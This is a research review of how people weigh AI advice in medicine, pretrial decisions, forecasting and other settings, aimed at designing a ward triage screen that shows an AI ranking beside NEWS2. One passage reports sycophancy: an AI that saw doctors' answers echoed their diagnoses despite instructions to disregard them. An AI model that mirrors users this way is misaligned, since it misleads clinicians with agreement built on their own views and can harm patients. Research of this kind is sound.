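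The drop would not necessarily be the same size in real screening. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 at screening, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. In practice, readers may see long runs of mammograms that the AI has correctly cleared, which could make them defer to it more or make deferring less harmful.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* shows how a low AI ranking can change the way people work. The software listed examinations that the AI had tagged "normal" separately, so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another. Some radiologists read all of these in the AI software, then switched to software without AI for the rest, so they used the AI mainly on cases it had marked as normal. They switched partly for convenience, since colleagues could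 discuss a suspicious case more easily if everyone had used the same program.

### Agreement on 60,000 lung scans

Laboratory and test-set studies can't show how deference develops over years of ordinary work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a large hospital system, including 62,915 taken after the hospitals began using an AI tool. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a gray symbol.

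Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot, but only 84% of the time when it found one. This looks like the asymmetry in the phishing trial, but it could arise even if the radiologists ignored the AI.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot. The AI and a radiologist who never sees its output each detect 90% of clots and wrongly report a clot in 2% of patients without one, and their errors are unrelated. The AI flags 108 patients, and the radiologist also flags about 81 of them (75%). The AI clears the other 892, and the radiologist also clears about 865 of them (97%). Agreement is higher on negative results because most patients have no clot and both readers usually classify those patients correctly.

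In the hospitals' data, the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common. The AI alone found a clot in 1.7% of scans, and the radiologist alone found one in 1.6%. The agreement rates of 97% and 84% differ mostly because the AI cleared more than eight times as many scans as it flagged. Without a comparison group like the phishing trial's control arm, agreement rates therefore can't show whether reviewers defer more on low-ranked cases.

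The change over time is harder to dismiss. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, and then the rate roughly leveled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations. The radiologists may have learned to trust the tool after seeing that the flagged patients often did have clots. They may have stopped checking as carefully. Or hospitals may have encouraged them to agree with the AI, since missing a clot the AI had found could lead to a lawsuit.

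The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether the radiologists learned to judge the AI's flags better or just deferred to them more. Of every 100 flagged scans, they rejected 30 in the first year and 12 in the second. If 88 of every 100 contained a clot, they missed at least 18 clots in the first year and may have read every scan correctly in the second. If only 70 did, the first year's rejections could all have been correct, and the 18 additional diagnoses in the second year could all be false. To find out which happened, the hospital would need someone who hadn't seen the AI's result to reread a sample of flagged scans from both years. Repeat scans are a poor substitute, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days and a clot may have dissolved by then.

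Average rates also hide large differences between radiologists. Those who disagreed most with the AI (the 95th percentile) rejected about 65% of its positive results at first, 30% in the second year and about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest this may reflect a period of too much deference followed by a return to independent judgment. The extreme rates need some caution because the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and saw around seven positive AI results a year, so a single rejection changes that person's rate by 14 points.

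Years of experience did not reliably predict how often a radiologist rejected the AI's findings. Women rejected them less often than men (12% versus 18%), but this was one of several comparisons and the evidence for a difference was not strong.

### Following errors that raise a case's priority

Reviewers sometimes follow false alarms too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. Where the AI had wrongly marked a normal vessel, inexperienced readers gave an unremarkable rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The number went from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 of 30 both times for very experienced readers.

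This suggests a limit to the prediction. An expert can recognize that the spot the AI has marked is a normal vessel, but a beginner may not. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study were experienced, and most of Bono's analysts had at least a year in the job. On a ward with many newly qualified nurses, a patient the AI wrongly ranks first may also take time that other patients need.

But experience does not fully protect people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among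 inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Training people to use AI critically may not be enough to keep them from following its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the others got deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points.

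Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from bad advice misleading physicians and how much from the loss of good advice. Even a physician who noticed an error and ignored it would score lower than one who had been given a correct answer. The trial also doesn't test the prediction about low rankings, because the errors concerned diagnosis rather than how urgently a case needed review.

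*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw a piece of student work graded 5 out of 10. Some saw work that deserved an 8, which made the grade too harsh, and the rest saw work that deserved a 2, which made it too lenient. Half the teachers were told that a colleague had given the grade, and half that an AI system had. A list beside the work showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could calculate the fair grade.

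When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 22%. The label made no detectable difference when the grade was too lenient. Under either label, many teachers stayed close to the 5 even though the list gave them the answer.

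Teachers deferred to the AI only when its grade was too harsh, which resembles a ranking that is too low. Accepting a harsh grade doesn't save a teacher any work, so the chance to skip work can't explain the deference. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers who left the harsh grade standing tended to rate the AI as more able and responsible. Teachers gave those ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

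What people say about AI also poorly predicts whether they will follow it. In an interview in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said the teachers had rated the AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague. They still accepted its harsh grading mistakes, and this effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers. A ward that picked its most enthusiastic AI users to check the rankings might therefore be picking the wrong people, although one experiment on school grades is weak evidence for that.

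### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

Reviewers don't always follow a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a US child-welfare hotline where call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation, with the help of a risk score from a statistical model. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the model, so some of the scores they saw were too high or too low. The researchers could later calculate what the scores should have been.

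The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the software fault behind the wrong scores, so they must have been responding to something else about the case. The evidence comes from real decisions about families, which makes it stronger in that respect than a test with invented errors. It does not show that the screeners caught every mistake, and errors from a software fault may be easier to spot than a working model's errors, because a fault can produce a score that plainly doesn't fit the family's history.

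The screeners' job also differed from the analysts' in two ways that probably helped. The screeners had the caller's account and could look up the county's records, so they had their own information to compare with the score. They also had to make a decision on every call, so they could not leave a report unreviewed because its score was low.

### How the same reviewer can discount and defer

These results seem to conflict with the previous section, where Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gave the AI too little weight. How much reviewers have done before they see the AI's output may explain the difference. In a judge-advisor experiment, participants have committed to an estimate, and have reasons for it, before they see the advice. Bono's Aware analysts saw the verdict on the same page as the question, before they opened the folder with the email's contents. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively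 Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. At the hospitals in the lung-clot study, by contrast, the AI's alert almost always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, and the radiologists rejected a fair number of its findings.

It also takes less work to check a high ranking than a low one. When the lung-clot tool finds a clot, it shows the radiologist the image and highlights the spot, so the radiologist can look there and decide whether the AI is right. When it finds nothing, the radiologist can only check by searching through hundreds of images, which is as much work as reading the scan without the tool. A phishing agent can explain a "malicious" verdict by pointing to a fake link, but for a "not malicious" verdict it can only list what it did not find. Bono's analysts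 were willing to spend time checking when they had something to check, since the Aware arm spent 53% more time per malicious email than the control arm.

Reviewers notice the AI's false alarms more easily than its misses, and the effect of this difference may also build up over time. After a few months, a nurse could remember many false alarms and no misses. The nurse would then discount high rankings and trust low ones, which would be reasonable given what they had seen.

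None of the studies above tests this last explanation, but a ward can check whether its own records miss the pattern. Suppose the AI ranks 30 patients, and the nurse has time to examine and score the top ten. For those ten, the nurse moves 30% of the way toward the AI score on average, so the log shows a weight of 0.3 and the manager worries that the nurse is ignoring the AI. The nurse leaves the other 20 patients where the AI ranked them, which gives the AI a weight of 1 for each, but the log omits them because the nurse gave them no first score. Across all 30 patients, the AI's average weight is 0.77.

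## What a second ranking on the screen changes

In almost every study so far, the reviewer had one source of advice, whereas the nurse on the ward has both an AI ranking and a fixed rule. Researchers do not seem to have tested how much weight people give to an AI ranking and a deterministic baseline when they see the two side by side. The evidence is therefore all by analogy, from studies of people who either used a fixed rule alone or saw several opinions from AI systems or other people.

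### Judges with a points-based score

Some US courts give judges a risk score to consider when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. One such score, the Public Safety Assessment, works much like NEWS2. Staff score nine factors, such as age and criminal history, to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a second fixed formula turned these ratings into a recommendation that the judge either release the person on a signature or demand cash bail.

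*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, reports that judges who received the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. This differs from what the trial itself shows. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,891 decisions made with and without the score.

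| Judge's decision matched the rule's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Rule recommended release on a signature | 85% | 89% |
| Rule recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |

Judges who never saw the recommendation agreed with it 70% of the time. Showing it to them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so it changed about one in five of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. Part of that effect may come from the person's criminal history, which was also on the printout, or from the lawyers at the hearing, who could read the printout too, rather than from the recommendation itself.

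This small response isn't necessarily automation neglect, because the rule may have deserved little weight. On its own, it would have made more errors than the judges about missed court dates and new violent crime, and the judges' error rate was the same with and without it. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found a larger shift at one high score. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, the share released on a signature fell from 58% to 45%. But the rates of new crime and missed court dates didn't change. Griffin and colleagues think this is probably because the score did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk people and bail changed the behavior of only about 5% of them.

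Judges differ widely in how often they follow a tool's recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the tool often penalized criminal history more than the tool did. If the score already includes that history, as it does in Dane County, these judges may be counting it twice.

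### Planners who adjust a statistical forecast

Companies often start with a statistical forecast of demand, which planners then keep or change, usually in a meeting with sales and marketing staff. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analyzed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, planners' changes improved accuracy at three of them. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

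The team's earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the median errors before and after planners changed a forecast:

| | Three manufacturers: before | After | Retailer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners raised the forecast | 20.2% | 17.6% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Planners lowered the forecast | 20.7% | 15.7% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Some increases made forecasts much less accurate, which the medians don't show. At the manufacturers, the average error on raised forecasts went up from 29% to 40%. About a third of all changes were in the wrong direction. At the retailer, the smaller increases were in the right direction only 36% of the time, while the larger decreases were right 82% of the time.

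Fildes and colleagues argue that planners make a large change only when they have information they trust, such as a planned promotion. They attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism. Similarly, a nurse who moves a patient up eight places has probably seen something at the bedside, whereas many one-place moves may be noise. A ward can check this by comparing large and small moves with the reference scores.

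Planners at the manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts, but those at the retailer changed only 14% in one product group and 8% in the other. The retailer's planners left the rest unchanged, giving those forecasts a weight of 1.

Using last week's sales as the forecast would have been more accurate, on average, than either the retailer's statistical forecast or the planners' final one. Showing a cruder baseline in a second column can therefore be useful, if people give it some weight.

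### Two AI sources at once

The City Manager Game, Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment, shows how people divide weight between two sources. Its 69 participants played online for a university course assignment. Each acted as a city manager and forecast quantities such as the number of applications a municipal grant program would receive. They entered a first forecast, saw advice and then entered a final forecast, which counted for three quarters of the round's score.

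The advice was presented as coming from "enterprise AI" (described as the city's own decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance. Rounds 1 and 2 showed only enterprise AI, rounds 3 and 4 only personal AI, and rounds 5 and 6 only the expert, whose advice had a weight of 0.55. Rounds 7 and 8 showed both AIs. The last row of the table is a prediction calculated from the single-source rounds.

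| Advice shown | Weight on own first forecast | Weight on enterprise AI | Weight on personal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.35 | 0.65 | – |
| Personal AI | 0.45 | – | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Both, predicted | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

When personal AI was added alongside enterprise AI, people gave it a weight of 0.28, and the weight on enterprise AI fell by the same amount. The weight on people's own forecasts stayed at 0.35, so the weight on personal AI seems to have come from enterprise AI and not from those forecasts.

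The prediction uses the researchers' model, in which people weight each source by how precise they believe it is. With only one AI on screen, enterprise AI got 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 times the weight of the person's own forecast, and personal AI got 1.22 times. If those ratios had held with both AIs on screen, the person's share would have been 1 / (1 + 1.86 + 1.22) = 0.25. People kept more than that, which may be because they suspected that the two AIs would overlap or because they reserve about a third of the weight for themselves.

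The exact swap of 0.28 for 0.28 depends on which AI is treated as the first source and which participants are included. If personal AI is treated as the first source, adding enterprise AI lowered personal AI's weight by 0.27 and the person's own by 0.10. In an analysis with five more participants, enterprise AI alone got a weight of 0.70, so people's own share rose from 0.30 to 0.35 when the second AI was added. The safer conclusion is that a second source takes most of its weight from the first.

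Even that is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI alone and about 0.18 to 0.38 for personal AI's share of the pair. Everyone saw the two-source rounds after the single-source ones and with different tasks, so practice or the tasks could explain the changes. The participants were students, and both sources were labelled "AI". Nurses may treat NEWS2 quite differently, because they know it and can recalculate it by hand.

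In the second part of the game, enterprise AI's advice stayed on screen, but participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and in 20% with a ten-character code and the shortest time limit. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it, and three always did. Some reviewers may therefore give no weight to a baseline that takes effort to open, even if they would use it when it was on screen.

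In the third part, the researchers sometimes set enterprise AI's number so that the average of the two AIs was exactly right. Participants still missed by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 with ordinary advice, and the difference could be due to chance. A calculation using the weights from the first part suggests that most of the remaining error came from people's own first forecasts. A real advisor couldn't arrange its errors this way without knowing the answer, but two columns can err in opposite directions by accident. A reviewer who keeps a third of the weight on their own judgment then loses some of the benefit of averaging them.

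### More opinions, little more accuracy

In the first study in *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people each made 50 yes/no predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. People's final answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one when they predicted someone's income (74% right against 71%) and whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again (68% against 64%). There was no detectable difference when they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Five AIs brought no further gain over three.

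In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that a second opinion didn't improve accuracy. In their first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. Those who also saw another worker's opinion followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy didn't change. In a second experiment with 516 people, two of the four groups that saw a second opinion were less accurate than the group with the AI alone. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

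Some of these second opinions were poor. One set came from workers who had agreed with the AI on only about 6 of the 20 reviews. They could have been right about at most 11 reviews, or 55%: those 6 and the 5 that the AI got wrong. A reasonably accurate baseline would be a better second opinion.

The participants also rushed. The 20 reviews were nearly 300 words each, but the median time for the whole first experiment was 176 seconds. Most people can't have read the reviews properly, so the results come from people who skimmed and relied on the advice. They are a poor guide to how a careful nurse would behave, though perhaps a fair guide to how an analyst with hundreds of alerts left to review would.

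### When the rankings agree

If the AI ranking and the baseline both put bed 4 first, the nurse will probably feel surer about going there. In *More Isn't Always Better*, confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when three AIs agreed, and fell by about 0.2 when one dissented. People also switched to a unanimous panel's answer far more often, including when the panel was wrong:

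| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right panel, unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to a right majority, split 2–1 | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept a right first answer against a wrong panel, unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a right first answer against a wrong majority, split 2–1 | 60% | 75% | 65% |

The researchers attribute this partly to pressure to conform. The evidence for that is thin, since participants rated the pressure they felt at only 1.1 to 1.6 out of 6. Unanimous panels were also right more often, so it made sense to follow them more. The researchers didn't choose which cases would be unanimous, so those cases may have differed in other ways.

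Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they share inputs. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time about a yes/no question with both answers equally common. If their errors are unrelated, they are right 84% of the time when they agree. If the second merely repeats the first, they are right only 70% of the time. The AIs in the experiment were decision trees from a single model, trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three separate advisors. The experiment had no panel with separate data, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed the difference. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists seemed to treat overlapping evidence as independent, which suggests that many people would not.

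Lu and colleagues found no sign that people followed the AI more when a second opinion agreed with it. This may be because their participants already followed the AI most of the time without a second opinion, which left little room for an increase. Agreement could still make people more confident without changing their answers, as advice close to people's own estimates did in Schultze and colleagues' experiments.

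A ward can use a figure from its own records instead of the nurse's impression. If 60% of the patients both rankings placed in the top ten turned out to be urgent, compared with 57% of all the patients the AI ranking placed there, the baseline's agreement adds very little evidence that a patient is urgent.

### When the rankings disagree

The patient in bed 11 is second in the AI ranking and last on NEWS2. The nurse could go to the bedside to find out why the rankings differ. The nurse could also do whatever already seemed best, since one of the two rankings will support each choice.

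There is some evidence that reviewers look more closely when opinions conflict. Lu and colleagues' participants took longer over each review when the second opinions often contradicted the AI. In the table above, people whose first answer was right were much more likely to keep it when the panel was split than when it unanimously disagreed with them.

But the same people also stuck to wrong first answers more often. When people had first disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time with unanimous panels and 47% to 51% with split ones. Split panels seem to have made people keep their own answers more often without making them better at telling when to do so.

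Lu and colleagues' results show much the same thing. Their statistical model implies these rates of following the AI, for a typical participant and a second opinion from workers who usually agreed with it:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Second opinion agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Second opinion disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A dissenting opinion reduced the rate at which reviewers followed the AI by 20 percentage points when the AI was right and by 24 when it was wrong. If reviewers had treated the disagreement as a reason to study the case, they would have abandoned the AI mainly when it was wrong.

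This pattern fits the idea of a licence to choose but doesn't prove it. Lu and colleagues didn't record participants' first judgments, so nobody knows which answer each person preferred at the start. People who were confused, or who gave each source a fixed weight, could produce similar figures.

When the AI ranking and the baseline disagree, the nurse also has no majority to follow. With five AIs, accuracy improved after advice when the panel split 4–1, but not when it split 3–2. In a one-to-one split, the nurse needs to know what each column measures and why they differ.

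Merging the two rankings into a single score would hide their disagreement, so the nurse would lose the warning that they conflict on bed 11. She or he might also give the merged score more weight than separate rankings. The symposium at which Darrah and colleagues presented their abstract included a talk on why people heed several advisors more when they see the advice combined.

### What to expect from an AI ranking beside a baseline

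The predictions below are inferred from these studies, and no experiment has tested them. Adding a baseline to a screen that already shows an AI ranking will probably reduce the weight reviewers give the AI more than the weight they give their own judgment. Reviewers will often give the baseline too much weight when it shares inputs with the AI, since even a modest 0.2 would be five times the 0.04 that was warranted in the earlier example. When the two rankings agree, reviewers will be more confident and may check less, so errors the rankings share will be harder to catch. When the rankings disagree, reviewers will follow the AI less, whether or not it is right. They will therefore catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its good advice, and overall accuracy may hardly change.

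The baseline should help more when it is accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong, and when reviewers have time to find out why the two rankings differ. Reviewers could also give it less weight than this predicts, as the Dane County judges' small response to a fixed rule suggests.

The missing experiment would show reviewers the same cases in four versions, with the AI ranking only, the baseline only, both, or neither. With 80 cases and four groups of reviewers, each group could see 20 cases in each version, with the versions rotated across groups so that every case appears in all four. Comparing "both" with "AI only" would measure the effect of adding the baseline, and comparing it with "baseline only" would measure the effect of adding the AI ranking. The version with neither would show what reviewers decide unaided.

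The most informative cases would be those where unaided reviewers tend to be wrong, the AI is right, and the baseline supports the reviewers' mistake. If reviewers accept the AI's correction less often when they see both rankings than when they see only the AI's, the baseline is leading them to reject good advice. Cases where the AI is wrong and the baseline is right would show how much the baseline helps reviewers avoid the AI's errors.

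*Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial that already provides half of such an experiment. Judges in four Utah counties logged in to an online system, read each arrested person's file and recorded a decision, with the Public Safety Assessment included at random. This covers the "baseline only" and "neither" versions. Showing an AI ranking at random in the same system would provide the other two.

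## Deciding when the reviewer sees the AI ranking, if at all

The ward could show the nurse both columns as soon as the screen opens, or hold one back until the nurse has entered a score. It could also keep the AI ranking hidden throughout and use a rule to combine the nurse's judgment with the AI's.

No experiment seems to have compared these procedures using both an AI ranking and a deterministic baseline. The evidence comes from doctors diagnosing written cases, vets reading X-rays and members of the public doing online tasks, so it applies to the ward only by analogy.

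### Four procedures

| Procedure | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI first:** the nurse sees the AI ranking along with the case | It is quick, and the nurse is more likely to use good advice | The nurse may examine the patient less carefully and repeat the AI's mistakes |
| **Baseline first:** the nurse sees NEWS2, enters a score, then sees the AI ranking | The nurse starts from a rule that anyone can check, and the ward can see what the AI changes | The baseline can anchor the nurse too |
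| **Nurse first:** the nurse records a judgment before seeing either column | The ward gets the nurse's own view of the patient | The nurse may cling to that view and discount good advice |
| **AI never shown:** a rule combines the separate judgments | The AI can't influence the nurse, and nobody has to tell good advice from bad | A rule can't ask why the judgments differ, and some rules need a second nurse |

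Researchers have studied the second procedure least. Suppose the nurse sees that bed 11 has a NEWS2 score of 1, enters an urgency score of 20, then sees an AI score of 80 and moves to 35. The move gives the AI a weight of 0.25. The baseline didn't cause the move, because the nurse had seen it before entering the first score. But that first score of 20 may be based more on NEWS2 than on the patient's condition.

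The closest evidence comes from online shopping. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews swayed readers more when shown before the customers' own reviews than after, when readers often didn't revise their opinions at all. If a ward shows NEWS2 first, the AI ranking will therefore probably have less influence on reviewers, even for patients whose danger NEWS2 doesn't measure.

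### Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US doctors, almost all in internal medicine. Each doctor worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps.

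The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyze the case and then compare its conclusions with the doctor's. In one group, 27 doctors saw its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as medical reference sites, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise their answers after reading its response.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
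| Doctors with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders helped, and the 3-point difference between them could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts a doctor would act on.

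This is some evidence for showing the AI first, but the study's conditions favored doctors who followed it. A doctor who copied the AI throughout would have scored about 87%, and the researchers didn't insert any errors. The averages therefore can't show which group would have caught more of the AI's serious mistakes. Among doctors who saw the AI second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, so the advice sometimes did harm.

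### When the AI sees the reviewer's answer

The order also affected the AI's answers. When the doctor went first, the AI was given the doctor's answers along with the case. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor went first and 3% of those where the AI went first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

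The AI's answers sometimes reflected the doctor's even though it had been told to disregard them. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The AI's agreement may make the doctor more confident, even though its answer is partly based on the doctor's own.

A ward can keep the nurse's opinion from influencing the AI ranking by fixing the ranking before the nurse enters anything and by keeping the nurse's score out of the model's inputs. The opinion can also reach the model in less obvious ways. If the nurse writes "looks fine to me" in the notes and the model processes the notes every hour, the next AI ranking will partly reflect that opinion. NEWS2 is mostly unaffected, since five of its six readings are measurements.

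### Deference among the public and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the Columbia study mentioned earlier, on clinicians deferring more to an AI they see first. According to Columbia DBMI, *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 under a different title. In one experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. In the other, 153 primary care physicians tried to name skin diseases.

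Members of the public and physicians each judged 12 images twice. Some answered alone and then with the AI's suggestion. Others answered with the suggestion and then reconsidered with it hidden, so people in both orders ended up with the same information. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The estimated gap was half a point for the public and 2 points for physicians, though the gap for physicians could be several points.

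Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They base this mainly on the share of "deferential" participants, those who got no image right when the AI was wrong. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised that share by 8.4 percentage points among the public, which was not statistically significant after adjustment, and by 19 points among physicians who also saw explanations from a language model.

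That second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The 153 physicians were split across eight versions of the experiment, about 19 in each, so 19 points is three or four people. A physician could also get the label without deferring to the AI. Working alone, the physicians put the right disease first for only 11.5% of images, and the AI was wrong about only two or three of the images each physician saw. Most physicians would probably have missed all of those images without the AI. This problem affects both orders, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the count a poor measure of how much physicians deferred.

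### Making people decide first

Judge-advisor experiments have always collected a first estimate, mainly to measure the effect of advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested collecting a first estimate as a remedy for overreliance on AI. It was one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps that push a person to think before accepting an answer.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table covers only the meals the AI got wrong.

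| | AI shown at once | Forcing step before AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing steps helped, but people with no AI still did far better on these meals. Across all meals, including those the AI got right, people picked the right ingredient about as often with a forcing step (57%) as without one (56%). The figures combine the three forcing steps, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

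In a later study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, and the others saw it only after recording provisional answers. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed answers that differed from the AI's. In those cases, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

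Seeing the AI's output at once helped the radiologists only slightly, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because those who saw it at once also accepted more of its mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues summarize two earlier experiments with members of the public that also found little effect on accuracy. Recording a prediction first brought a marginal gain in one experiment and made no difference in the other.

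The order had very little effect on what the radiologists decided about critical or life-threatening findings. If the same held on a ward, order would matter least for the patients in most danger. But the X-rays contained only 91 findings, not all of them critical, which is too few to rely on this result in a ward.

### The price of a first judgment

Recording a judgment first protects the nurse's independence, but it also makes the nurse harder to persuade. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an analysis of 27 people in which the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have about a 25% chance at 5. The analysis adjusted for whether the first answer and the AI's answer were right, so better first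 answers alone don't explain why confident people switched less.

Professional pride may add to this. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that late AI advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior experts' sense of who they are. A nurse who knows that the AI ranking is coming may also give a hasty first score and then defend it.

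A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose a nurse decides whether each patient is urgent and is right 75% of the time without help. The AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Write h for the nurse's accuracy and a for the AI's. Let R be the share of right advice the nurse takes after a wrong first answer, and F the share of wrong advice the nurse takes after a right one. The final accuracy is then

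h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − h) × a × R

Suppose the nurse switches to the AI's answer half the time when only the AI is right, and 40% of the time when only the nurse is right. Of every 100 patients, both are right on 63.75. Only the nurse is right on 11.25, and the nurse keeps the right answer for 6.75 of them. Only the AI is right on 21.25, and the nurse accepts its answer for about 10.6 of them. With the AI's advice, the nurse is therefore right on about 81 patients, compared with 75 for the nurse alone and 85 for the AI alone.

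The table compares this nurse with others. The first row uses average rates from a large study described below, and nurses A and B are from the earlier example of yes/no decisions.

| | Right advice taken (R) | Wrong advice taken (F) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clings to first answers | 34% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Takes more advice | 50% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Nurse A | 60% | 60% | 0.81 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 0.85 |
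| Nurse B | 80% | 0% | 0.92 |

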